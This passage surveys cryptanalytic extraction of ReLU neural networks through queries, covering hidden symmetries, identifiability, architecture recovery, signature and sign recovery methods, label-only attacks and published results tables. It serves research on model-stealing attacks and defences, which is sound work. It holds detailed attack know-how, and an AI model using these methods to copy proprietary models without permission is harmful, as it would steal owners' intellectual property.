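Every ReLU network allows reordering and rescaling, but some have additional symmetries that depend on their particular weights. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four ways these symmetries arise. One is through a dead neuron in a later layer, whose weights can all change slightly without activating it.

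Another case involves two neurons in consecutive layers that are never active together. Take a network with a single input x, first-layer neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron g = ReLU(h₂ − wh₁ − 1). When x is positive, h₂ is zero and g's sum is −wx − 1, so g is zero for any w ≥ 0. When x is negative, h₁ is zero, so w has no effect on g. At x = −3, for example, g is 2 whether w is 0 or 1,000. No query can reveal w, even though h₁ and g are each active for some inputs.

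A later layer can also erase what an earlier one computed. If every neuron in the later layer is inactive throughout some part of the input space, the earlier neurons' creases there don't show up in the output. Any weight that matters only in that part can then change without affecting the output.

The fourth cause is a hidden layer whose outputs don't fill the space available to them. For example, three neurons that share two inputs produce points on a folded sheet in three dimensions. If a neuron in the next layer is active on only one flat piece of that sheet, many settings of its weights produce the same output on that piece, so they are interchangeable.

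Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a symmetry that makes the position of a crease impossible to determine. Suppose the network's output is

g = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1), with h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

The crease of h₁ is at x₁ = 0, but g is zero unless h₁ is above 1, so the output is flat on both sides of the crease and an attacker searching for changes in slope will not find it. We can move the crease to x₁ = −2 by using h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2), and compensate in the second layer with g = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 3). At (4, 1) the old network gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the new one gives 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. The two agree everywhere else too, because h₁ is always active when g is. This works in a larger network if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on h₁, negative weights on everything else, and a negative bias. A single second-layer neuron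 that was active near x₁ = 0 would make the crease visible and determine its position.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are in networks with random weights. They generated 5,000 networks of each architecture and estimated each one's functional dimension, the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function. If this number is below its maximum, the weights can move in some direction, besides those of the free scales, without affecting the output.

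| Inputs and neurons per layer | Full functional dimension, three hidden layers | Full functional dimension, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The estimated shares come from a finite sample of inputs and may be too low, but not too high. When the researchers kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. The networks were tiny and untrained, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work.

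### When order and scale are the only freedom

A network's weights are identifiable if reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve its function. In 1994, Charles Fefferman studied identifiability in networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. According to Grillo and Montúfar's summary of his result, the function determines the architecture and weights, up to the standard symmetries, if the network meets certain conditions. For tanh, these symmetries are reordering neurons and flipping their signs, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Neurons can't be freely rescaled, because tanh(2z) is not a constant multiple of tanh(z).

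ReLU is more difficult because its straight pieces can cancel, even in a network with one hidden layer. For example,

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (3, −1) the left side is 3 + 0 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 1 + 2. Replacing a neuron with its mirror image changes the output by a plane, as it did with neuron A. The three planes here, x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, add up to zero. The sign test from the worked example would fail on this network because the three rows are not linearly independent.

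Such a cancellation requires an exact relationship between the weights, which random weights almost never satisfy. Weights that avoid all such coincidences are called generic. Gegenfurtner and colleagues credit Petzka and colleagues (2020) with showing that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and generic weights has no symmetries except order and scale.

In a deeper network, the crease of a second-layer neuron is straight until it meets the crease of a first-layer neuron. There it usually bends, because the first-layer neuron switches on or off and changes the slope of the second-layer neuron's sum. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two neurons, so the attacker can measure the bend to recover that weight. The first-layer crease continues straight through the crossing, so the attacker can tell which neuron is in the earlier layer.

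Rolnick and Kording used this geometry in 2020 to recover the weights of deep ReLU networks. As Grigsby and colleagues restate them, the method has three conditions:

- The creases cross in general position. With two inputs, for example, no three of them pass through the same point.
- Every crease changes the slope of the output, at least in the part of the input space that the attacker uses.
- The crease of each neuron meets the crease of every neuron in the next layer.

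The third condition excludes cases like the neurons that were never active together, where there was no crossing to measure the weight w at.

Grillo and Montúfar point out two gaps in the theorem. It covers only networks that satisfy its conditions, so it doesn't rule out a network that violates them but computes the same function. It also leaves the signs in the last hidden layer undetermined. Grillo and Montúfar close both gaps for a large class of architectures. They prove that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is an open set of weights that are identifiable among all possible weights for that architecture. Because the set is open, every network in it can change slightly in any direction and remain in it, so these networks are not isolated exceptions.

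The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, so the theorem doesn't mean that most networks are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar leave open how much of the weight space the identifiable networks occupy. They also show that many of the same architectures have another open set in which the weights are not identifiable, even though removing any neuron would make it impossible to compute the function. Their construction puts two always-active neurons in the last hidden layer. The ReLU has no effect on either one, so the next layer can undo a mixing of the two, just as K can compensate for a change in Q.

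For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an exact answer, provided that the weights are generic and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Such a network has hidden symmetries if and only if the signs of its second-layer weights and biases show one of these patterns:

- Some neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, so it is dead.
- Some neuron's incoming weights and bias are all positive, so it is always active.
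- Every neuron has a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron and negative values everywhere else, which hides that neuron's crease.

The more weights a neuron has, the less likely they are to all have the same sign. Between 75% and 88% of the weight space is identifiable with four neurons in each hidden layer, and more than 99.9% with sixteen. Therefore, if a functionally equivalent copy of a wide network of this type has the same architecture, it nearly always contains the original weights, shuffled and rescaled.

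Grigsby and colleagues' figure of 66% for three hidden layers of fifteen neurons is far lower. Their method may have missed some independent directions, but depth also causes problems. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of neighboring layers is identifiable but the full network is not. In their example, the first two layers produce only a limited range of values, and every neuron in the third layer is active across that range.

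### Why the architecture is ambiguous too

A wider network can always compute the same function as a narrower one. Its designer can add dead neurons or split a neuron in two, since 3 ReLU(z) = ReLU(z) + 2 ReLU(z). A deeper network can also match a shallower one, because ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. This means ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z), so an extra layer can pass every value along. The 2-2-1 network in the worked example therefore has equivalents with the architectures 2-3-1 and 2-2-2-1, and infinitely many others. Queries can at best yield some architecture that fits. An attacker would normally look for a small one, which will be the owner's if the original has no redundant parts.

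Even among small architectures, the answer may not be unique. Grillo and Montúfar give an example with three creases that spread out from the point (1, 0). One network that computes it is

−ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₂) − 1)

and another is

−ReLU(ReLU(x₂ + 1) − ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) − 1)

At (3, 1), both networks output −1. Their architectures are 2-2-2-1 and 2-2-1-1, and in each, a different one of the three creases comes from the first layer. In a third network, the remaining crease comes from the first layer. So queries can't always determine even which layer a crease belongs to, although this example depends on non-generic weights.

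Queries can give some evidence of the minimum depth. If one crease bends where it meets a second, which itself bends where it meets a third, the three neurons normally must be in three different layers. Grillo and Montúfar use such chains to prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have widths of at least two can compute some functions that no shallower network with generic weights can, however wide. Their proof doesn't exclude a shallower network with specially chosen weights. And no chain of creases can establish a maximum depth, because the owner's network might contain layers that do nothing.

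### Attacks that don't assume the architecture

Researchers have recovered architectures in practice despite the limits on identifying them. For a fully connected network, in which every neuron has a weight on every output of the previous layer, the unknown part is a list of layer widths. The basic idea is to find these widths by counting neurons. In the worked example, a sufficiently long search finds creases with only two different signatures, so two first-layer neurons affect the output. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, consider the fully connected case settled, citing Rolnick and Kording's work and a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues, among others.

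Their own attack is on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, called a kernel, at many positions across an image. With a 5 × 5 kernel, each neuron depends on only 25 pixels, and its signature is zero everywhere else. The pattern of zeros and the repeated values in the signatures contain most of the information about the layer's design:

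| Design choice | Evidence in the recovered signatures |
|---|---|
| Convolutional or fully connected | Whether the nonzero entries form a small patch or cover the whole input |
| Kernel size | Size of the patch |
| Stride (how far the kernel moves each time) | Smallest distance between the starting points of two patches |
| Padding (whether the layer adds zeros around the image) | Patches that the image's edge cuts off |
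| Number of kernels | Number of distinct sets of values, ignoring scale |

Many convolutional networks also include pooling, which shrinks the image by replacing each small window of values with its maximum or average. Maximum pooling creates an extra type of crease, where two values in a window tie for the largest. The signature at such a crease is the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel. The width of the window is the largest shift divided by the stride, plus one. For example, if the stride is 1 and the copies are never more than two pixels apart in either direction, the window is 3 × 3. Average pooling creates no creases, but it shows up as blocks of repeated values when the attacker moves on to the next layer.

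Liu and colleagues tested the attack on small networks from earlier extraction papers, each with two convolutional layers. They recovered every architecture exactly, whether the oracle returned full scores or only labels. For one network, the complete extraction from full scores took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. Recovering the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds, and the attacker would have needed them anyway to find the weights.

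They also built a network whose kernel size, stride, padding or type of pooling varied from layer to layer, and again recovered all of it. Its three convolutional layers had one, two and three kernels, and it correctly classified 89.3% of its test images of handwritten digits. Practical image models have far more kernels per layer.

The method assumes a stack of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with ReLU activations, square kernels and standard types of padding and pooling, and it finds the settings within that family. The attacker therefore knows a good deal about the architecture in advance, although the paper describes the recovery as "without any prior architectural knowledge". Redundant parts also remain ambiguous. If the owner had stored a 3 × 3 kernel as a 5 × 5 kernel with a border of zeros, the outputs would be identical and the attack would recover a 3 × 3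 kernel.

### A network that takes 2⁸⁰ queries

For some networks, recovering even a functionally equivalent copy would take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some two-layer networks of width 3k take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can have. In the thirty-neuron example, k is 10 and p is 256, so extraction could require 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, queries. At a million queries per second, that would take about 38 billion years.

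A network of this sort can work like a combination lock. Suppose a feature x takes whole-number values and the secret value is a. Three neurons are enough to make a spike there:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a + 1) − 2 ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − 1)

At x = a, this expression equals 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. At x = a + 5 it equals 6 − 10 + 4 = 0, and it is also zero at every other whole number. Ten features with one spike each require thirty neurons. The network adds the ten spikes, subtracts 9 and applies a final ReLU, so it outputs 1 if all ten features have their secret values and 0 otherwise. An attacker who hasn't found the secret combination sees only zeros, each of which rules out just one combination.

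This is a worst case because nobody would want such a network as a classifier. It gives the same answer to practically every input, while a useful model has to respond to differences between inputs, and the attacker measures those responses. The lock would also be a poor defense. If an owner built one into a useful network, no attacker could be sure of having a perfect copy, but a copy without the lock would be wrong on only one combination in 2⁸⁰, and a thief would never notice.

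### Checking whether two networks are the same

Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing functional equivalence is NP-hard by relating it to subset sum, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Take the list 3, 5, 9, 14 and the target 19. Let each input be 1 if the corresponding number is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, so that s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + 14x₄ is the subset's total. Three neurons can make a spike at s = 19, as in the combination lock. This network differs from one that always outputs zero only if some subset adds up to 19, and 5 + 14 does. With four numbers there are 16 subsets to check, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰. A test that was fast for every pair of networks would therefore also solve subset sum quickly, which no known algorithm can do in general. (The example allows only inputs of 0 and 1, and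 a full proof also has to deal with the values in between.)

Many pairs of networks can still be easy to compare. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a fast test for networks with two hidden layers, provided the weights are generic and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Their identifiability result assumes the same conditions. If no crease is hidden, for example, the test checks whether the first-layer rows match up to order and positive scale, then compares the functions that the remaining layers compute. If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes hard again in the worst case. They suspect that it stays hard for wider networks even with generic weights, but have not proved it.

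An attacker can't run this test, because it requires the oracle's weights. An owner who obtained a suspected copy could.

### Why symmetry doesn't protect the owner

An attacker who recovers a layer's neurons in any order, at any positive scale, has a network that gives the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes. The number of possible orderings therefore doesn't protect a network the way the number of possible keys protects a cipher. A 128-bit cipher key has only about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far fewer than the 4 × 10²¹⁵ orderings of a 128-neuron layer, but just one of those values is correct and an attacker has to find it.

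Any member of the equivalence class is also good enough for reconnaissance. A copy with the same layer widths as the original takes the same amount of computation to run. Scale can affect further training, because gradient descent takes different steps when a neuron has very large incoming weights and very small outgoing ones. However, the thief can choose more balanced scales before training starts.

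## How deep and how large a network can be recovered?

The attack on neurons A and B was simple because they formed the only hidden layer. Every crease belonged to that layer, and the attacker could measure each weight separately by changing one input feature. In a deeper network, a crease may come from any layer. The inputs to the second layer are the outputs of the first, which the attacker can influence but not set. About half the neurons in a layer are inactive at a typical input, which hides the weights leading out of them. Small errors in recovering one layer also distort the measurements of the next.

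A small network shows the first three problems. Keep A and B and add a third first-layer neuron, C:

a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

c = ReLU(x₂)

Let the second layer contain a neuron D whose sum is a + 2b − c − 5. D's crease is a bent line with four straight stretches. Three of them are enough for the example:

| Stretch of D's crease | Active first-layer neurons | D's sum there | Apparent signature |
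|---|---|---|---|
| just below (1, 0) | A and B | 4x₁ + x₂ − 4 | (1, 0.25) |
| from (1, 0) to (1, 1) | A, B and C | 4x₁ − 4 | (1, 0) |
| above (1, 1) | B and C | 2x₁ + x₂ − 3 | (1, 0.5) |

The last column lists what an attacker would compute after mistaking a critical point of D for one of a first-layer neuron. The result depends on where the point lies along D's crease. Every critical point of A gives (1, −0.5), because A's crease is a single straight line.

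Carlini and colleagues used this difference to find the first layer. They collected critical points along random lines, ran the one-layer procedure on all of them, and kept the signatures that appeared more than once. They expected points from deeper layers to give signatures that matched no others and could be discarded. Finding each of N hidden neurons at least twice takes well over N log N points (N log N is about 150 when N is 40).

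### Recovering a row in pieces

Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and signs, they can compute a, b and c for any input. They can then "peel off" that layer and treat D as a first-layer neuron with inputs a, b and c. But they can't vary those inputs freely, because c can never be negative and two input features can't move three hidden values independently. So the attacker steps from the critical point in several random directions, calculates how the hidden values change in each, measures how the output's slope changes, and solves a system of linear equations for D's weights.

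At the critical point (1.25, −1), A and B are active and C is not. The change in gradient is proportional to (4, 1), and it has to be a combination of the rows of A and B:

p(2, −1) + q(1, 1) = (4, 1)

The solution is p = 1 and q = 2. C contributes nothing here, so the attacker has only a partial signature, (1, 2, ?). At (0.5, 2), where B and C are active, the same method gives (?, 2, −1). Each measurement has its own unknown scale factor, so the second could instead be (?, 4, −2), but B's entry appears in both, so the attacker can use it to match their scales. Merging them then gives (1, 2, −1), D's full row. In wider layers, two partial signatures usually share several entries. If those entries aren't all in the same ratio, the measurements come from different neurons and the attacker doesn't merge them.

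Some entries may still be missing after many random searches, in which case the attacker can follow the neuron's crease to a place where a previously inactive neuron switches on. From (1.25, −1), D's crease leads to (1, 0), where C becomes active. The attacker already has C's weights, so finding that crossing takes no queries in principle, but D's crease bends there in an unknown direction. Carlini and colleagues search the perimeter of a small square around the crossing. The perimeter meets each of the two creases twice. They keep doubling the square's size until it reaches a third crease, and the meeting points that aren't on C's crease show where D's continues.

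### Keeping errors from growing

With exact arithmetic, these steps could continue to the last layer. In practice, Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer's weights grew to one in ten thousand in the second. An error that size can make the third layer unrecoverable, because the attacker's calculated hidden values no longer match the real ones closely enough.

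Their remedy relies on the positions of creases, which an attacker can measure more accurately than slopes. Suppose the attacker has estimated D's row as (1, 2, −1.01), which implies a critical point at (0.51, 2). The attacker searches near that point and finds the real crease at (0.5, 2), where b is 3.5 and c is 2. D's sum must be zero there, so 2 × 3.5 + 2r − 5 = 0, and the corrected weight r is −1. A full correction needs at least as many such points as the previous layer has neurons.

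The search has to be long enough to reach the intended crease but short enough to avoid other neurons' creases. Carlini and colleagues chose a length at which about half the searches fail, then fitted the weights with a method that tolerates bad points. This reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about one in 33,000 to one in 34 billion or better. The correction sometimes failed, in which case they kept the old weights.

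### Why signs took up to 2ⁿ guesses

The remaining problem was to find which side of each crease was active. In the one-layer example, the attacker raised and lowered one neuron's sum while holding the others constant. Doing this in a deep network requires enough control over the layer's inputs, which can't be negative. The method works only if the network is sufficiently contractive, meaning each layer is much narrower than the one before. Canales-Martínez and colleagues put the necessary reduction at roughly a factor of two per layer.

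For other networks, Carlini and colleagues guess the signs of the current layer's neurons and test the guess. They follow the crease of a single neuron in the next layer, collecting critical points until every neuron in the current layer has been active at some of them and inactive at others. If all the signs are right, one set of weights and one bias make the next neuron's sum zero at all of these points. If any sign is wrong, there are almost certainly no weights and bias that do this. The test doesn't show which sign is wrong, so the attacker may have to try every combination.

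A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for the three neurons in the example, about a million for 20 neurons, and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. The attacker tests every combination on the same critical points, so the guesses require no new queries. The number of queries therefore grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, while the computing time doubles with each added neuron.

### What the 2020 attack recovered

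The largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, for a total of 100,480 weights. Extraction took about 3 million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004 (2^−24.7) on any input in the test region.

This network had only one hidden layer. The deeper ones were much smaller:

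| Architecture | Weights | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 (about 66,000) | 2^−38.0 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^17.1 (about 140,000) | 2^−38.7 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 (about 371,000) | 2^−40.4 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 (about 228,000) | 2^−23.4 |

(The paper gives 420 parameters for the second network, but its layer widths imply 620 weights.) The attack took about 30 queries per weight on the large one-layer network and about 200 on the network with three hidden layers, but it was still a big improvement for deep networks. Rolnick and Kording's method had needed about 4 million queries for the first network in the table and had failed in all ten attempts on the second.

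Carlini and colleagues also found copies that matched the original to within 2^−45 on a billion test inputs, even though reordering and rescaling the copies' weights did not reproduce the original's. They suspected that these networks had further symmetries, which would fit the hidden symmetries later researchers described.

### Finding signs without guessing

In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the guessing with three methods whose cost grows polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the layer width. The simplest finds all of a layer's signs at once from a system of linear equations. Take the original two-neuron network,

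f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 0.5

The attacker has the signatures (1, −0.5) and (1, 1), with biases −0.5 and 1, but not their signs. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. If u and v are the effects of the two neurons on the output at this point, then

0.1u + 0.1v = −0.1

−0.05u + 0.1v = −0.1

The solution is u = 0 and v = −1. The first neuron has no effect, so it must be inactive at (0, 0). Its recovered sum there is −0.5, as expected for an inactive neuron, so its sign is right. The second neuron is active and its recovered sum is 1, so its sign is right too. Three queries determine both signs, and n neurons would need n + 1.

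This method needs as many independent equations as there are neurons, but the number available is at most the smallest number of active neurons in any earlier layer. If every layer has 256 neurons and half are active, the attacker gets about 128 equations for 256 unknowns.

For most layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues instead use a statistical method they call the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a critical point of one neuron and makes a small change to the input that affects this neuron's sum more than the others', then makes the opposite change from the same point. The larger output change probably marks the neuron's active side, because the ReLU blocks its contribution on the inactive side.

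A single test can be wrong because the other neurons' values also change slightly. If the target neuron contributes 5 and the others −2, the output changes by 3 on the active side and by 2 on the other, so the attacker correctly picks the side with the larger change. If the target contributes only 3, the changes are 1 and 2, and the attacker picks the wrong side. The other neurons' effects on the output vary between critical points, so the attacker repeats the test at many of them and takes a majority vote. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 points per neuron and re-examined the tenth of neurons with the closest votes.

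Voting doesn't help in the last hidden layer, where each neuron's effect on the output is the same everywhere, but the attacker can instead find the signs by solving another system of equations. The attacker first measures each neuron's output weight from the change in slope at its crease, which doesn't depend on the neuron's sign. For any input, each neuron then has two possible contributions to the output, one for each sign. The attacker uses the total output at enough random inputs to solve for the correct signs. For a layer of n neurons, this takes 4n + 1 queries, or 1,025 for 256 neurons, not counting those used to find critical points.

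### Thirty minutes on 256 cores

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. It had 1,249,802 parameters and classified 52.5% of the test images correctly. The abstract describes techniques that can extract "all the real-valued parameters" of a network, and gives a time of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for this one. (The introduction says 32.)

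Those 30 minutes covered only sign recovery. The experiment took every neuron's signature as given and found one plus or minus sign for each of the 2,048 hidden neurons. Nobody had obtained this network's signatures through queries. The experiment showed that finding the signs need not take exponential time, which had been the known obstacle, but it did not extract the network's 1.2 million parameters.

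A year later, *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), by Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, pointed out this limit. The 2023 work had assumed, without testing, that finding signatures would take relatively little time. When Foerster and colleagues ran both phases, finding signatures was the bottleneck. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they recovered the first three layers. After 36 hours on the fourth, they had recovered six of its 16 neurons. A separate 36-hour attack on the eighth layer recovered none.

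Liu and colleagues concluded in *Navigating the Deep* that no earlier method could efficiently recover a network beyond its third hidden layer. They mention one exception, an attack that reached the fourth layer of a network in which that layer was unusually narrow. Two steps of the 2020 method produced wrong results in deeper layers, so more computing power would not have solved the problem.

### Two faults in the signature method

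The middle stretch of D's crease shows the first fault. At (1, 0.5), A, B and C are all active, and the attacker has to solve

p(2, −1) + q(1, 1) + r(0, 1) = (4, 0)

This system has two equations in three unknowns. The correct row (1, 2, −1) is a solution, but so are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 4, −4). The original attack would record one of the many solutions as a signature, usually a wrong one.

In this example the shortage comes from having only two input features. An image classifier has hundreds, but if only three neurons are active in its first layer and five in its second, the attacker can move the second layer's outputs in at most three independent directions. The risk increases with depth because every earlier layer can be the bottleneck. On an MNIST classifier with eight neurons per layer, Liu and colleagues found that only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique solution.

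Their fix is to keep the whole set of solutions at each point and look for what two sets have in common. The solutions at (1, 0.5) all have the form (p, 4 − 2p, 3p − 4). At (1.25, −1), q is twice p, so 4 − 2p = 2p, which gives p = 1 and the row (1, 2, −1). A real attack requires more shared equations than unknowns, so that solutions from two different neurons are very unlikely to fit together by chance. With this method, at least 90% of the target layer's critical points became usable.

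The second fault comes from the assumption that deeper neurons never give consistent signatures. The points (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.7) both lie on the middle stretch of D's crease. An attacker looking for first-layer neurons would get the signature (1, 0) at both and add a nonexistent neuron to the first layer. This happens whenever two critical points of a deep neuron have the same active neurons in the layers between it and the layer under attack.

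Liu and colleagues remove most of these false neurons in two steps. They first calculate about 100 places where the crease through a critical point should cross creases they have already recovered, and query the oracle to check that the crease passes through those places. If it doesn't, it must have bent at a neuron they haven't found yet, so it comes from a deeper layer. A deep crease can still pass this test, so they then discard candidate neurons that have few supporting points, that match many points already known to be deep, or that have many weights missing.

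This fault affects wide layers less, because two points rarely have exactly the same active neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, 100,000 critical points produced 189 candidates with more than two supporting points, and only three of those candidates were false. But comparing sets of solutions becomes much slower as layers get wider.

Recovering the signs also needed more work. The neuron wiggle performs poorly in narrow layers, where a change aimed at one neuron moves the others almost as much. With all earlier layers supplied correctly, it found 44 of 56 signs in layers two to eight of the MNIST classifier. Foerster and colleagues had gone back to trying every combination of signs for the uncertain neurons. Liu and colleagues instead use the wiggle's highest-confidence signs to supply missing equations in the linear system, then solve for the rest, and they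 found all 56 signs this way. On the 256-neuron CIFAR-10 network from 2023, again with the earlier weights supplied, their method made no mistakes, while the wiggle alone made 15.

### Eight layers of eight neurons

With these changes, Liu and colleagues extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using only queries and knowledge of the architecture. The CIFAR-10 network took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. The MNIST network took about 300 million queries and under two hours. Both required roughly 40,000 queries per weight, over a thousand times as many as the one-layer network in 2020.

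They report recovering 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's effective weights, those that can influence the output somewhere in the region they searched. This figure mostly reflects the first layer, which has 24,576 weights, while the seven sets of weights between hidden layers have 448 in total. In the third to eighth layers, they recovered between 90% and 95% of the effective weights.

A few missing weights can affect many inputs, so Liu and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of the input space on which no missing weight has any effect. Coverage was 73% for the CIFAR-10 network and 75% for the MNIST network. On the covered inputs, the MNIST copy's output was within about 0.003% of the original's.

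More queries would not necessarily close the gap. Some weights connect an earlier neuron to a later one whose critical points all lie where the earlier neuron is inactive. The attacker can't measure these weights, even though they affect the output. In the MNIST network, one such weight mattered on 11% of the input space. In a test that supplied the correct earlier layers, doubling the number of critical points raised that network's coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%.

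Width also limited the attack. On a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found 12 of the 16 signatures, but not precisely enough to determine their signs. When Liu and colleagues gave the attack the correct preceding layers, it recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each of the deeper layers. The failure therefore came from errors that had built up in earlier layers, and Liu and colleagues name floating-point error as the main remaining limit on the full attack.

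They reduced these errors in two ways. First, they rescaled the equations before solving them, because each recovered neuron has an arbitrary scale, and very different scales within a layer make the next layer's equations sensitive to small errors. This made the measured weights about ten times more precise in one test. Second, they avoided critical points where the slope barely changes, because a small error in the measured slope moves the calculated position of such a point a long way. Others are working on the same problem, including Xu, Zhang and Wang in *Finite-Precision Error Analysis of Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026).

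### Using every output

Combining all of a classifier's outputs, as Abad and colleagues do, makes the signatures more precise and also reveals something about the later layers. Suppose neuron A, with incoming weights (2, −1), feeds two outputs with weights 3 and −2. Crossing A's crease changes the gradients of the two outputs by

(6, −3) and (−4, 2)

Both are multiples of (2, −1), as before. The multipliers are 3 and −2, so the attacker also learns that A's outgoing weights are in the ratio 3 to −2. A neuron whose effect on one output is too small to notice may still have a noticeable effect on another.

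For neurons in the last hidden layer, these outgoing weights are the weights of the output layer. An attacker might therefore work on a deep network from both ends, leaving fewer layers for errors to accumulate in. According to Abad and colleagues, this doesn't work yet because the attacker can't see the values entering the output layer, which leaves that layer's biases partly undetermined and, in general, the signs too. The attacker also can't tell for certain which creases come from the last hidden layer. Their experiments used networks with one hidden layer and started from critical points already located, so the work improves one step of the attack but doesn't extend it to deeper networks.

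### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, recovering one kernel gives the attacker the incoming weights of many neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on such networks without changes, because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer.

Liu, Ma and colleagues report that Chen, Tang and colleagues showed in 2026 that this isn't true of networks with max pooling. Pooling hides a neuron's crease wherever a neighbor in its pooling window has a larger value. It also adds creases where two values tie, which the ordinary method would wrongly identify as neurons.

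Chen and colleagues turned the ties into a source of information. Suppose a kernel has two weights, k₁ and k₂, and the values it produces from the patches (3, 1) and (2, 4) tie for the maximum. Both values include the same bias, so it cancels:

3k₁ + k₂ = 2k₁ + 4k₂

This gives k₁ = 3k₂. Each tie provides one equation, and enough ties determine the whole kernel up to scale.

In 2026, other groups extended the approach to deeper convolutional networks and to average pooling, in one case using only labels. Qaiss and colleagues also describe an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses a device's electromagnetic emissions to determine whether individual ReLUs are active. That attack needs physical access to the hardware, so it provides little evidence about what queries alone can achieve.

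The table compares the main attacks that use raw output scores. A superscript gives the number of hidden layers of the same width, so 8⁸ means eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Parameter counts exclude biases, except for the 2023 network.

| Year and source | Architecture | Parameters | Access | Queries | Phases run without inside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Carlini and colleagues | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | One raw score | 3.0 million | All |
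| 2020, Carlini and colleagues | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | One raw score | 228,000 | All |
| 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 3072-256⁸-10 | 1,249,802 | Ten raw scores, plus every neuron's signature | At least 600 per neuron for the wiggle | None; signs only, with signatures supplied |
| 2025, Liu and colleagues | 3072-8⁸-10 | 25,104 | Raw scores | 930 million | All, with 73% coverage |
| 2025, Liu and colleagues | 784-8⁸-1 | 6,728 | One raw score | 300 million | All, with 75% coverage |
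| 2025, Liu and colleagues | 784-16⁸-1 | 14,352 | One raw score | 590 million before it stopped | Both phases through layer 6; part of layer 7's signatures |
| 2026, Liu, Ma and colleagues | Two convolutional layers, then fully connected | – | All raw scores | 1.5 million | All, including the architecture |

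## Does hiding or rounding the scores stop the attack?

All the attacks in that table depend on raw scores with many accurate digits. An owner can round the scores or return only a label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the papers on the earlier attacks, including the one from 2020, all described label-only access as a defense against functionally equivalent extraction.

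Replacing logits with full-precision probabilities hides very little. In the photograph example, the logarithm of 70.5/25.9 is about 1, which is the difference between the dog and cat logits. That difference has creases just as the logits do. Returning only the label hides far more. If every input near a crease is labeled "dog", the attacker can't measure a slope there and won't notice the crease. The attacker can only find places where the label changes, where two classes tie and usually no neuron is switching.

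### What the shape of the boundary reveals

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. Its shape contains information about the neurons, as a small network shows. Take neurons A and B from the earlier example and add C to the same layer:

g(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 2 ReLU(x₂) + 0.5

The service answers "yes" when g is above zero and "no" otherwise. All the "no" inputs lie in a four-sided region:

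| Side of the region | Active neurons | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) to (1/6, −2/3) | B | x₁ + x₂ = −0.5 |
| (1/6, −2/3) to (0.7, 0) | A and B | 5x₁ − 4x₂ = 3.5 |
| (0.7, 0) to (1.5, 2) | A, B and C | 5x₁ − 2x₂ = 3.5 |
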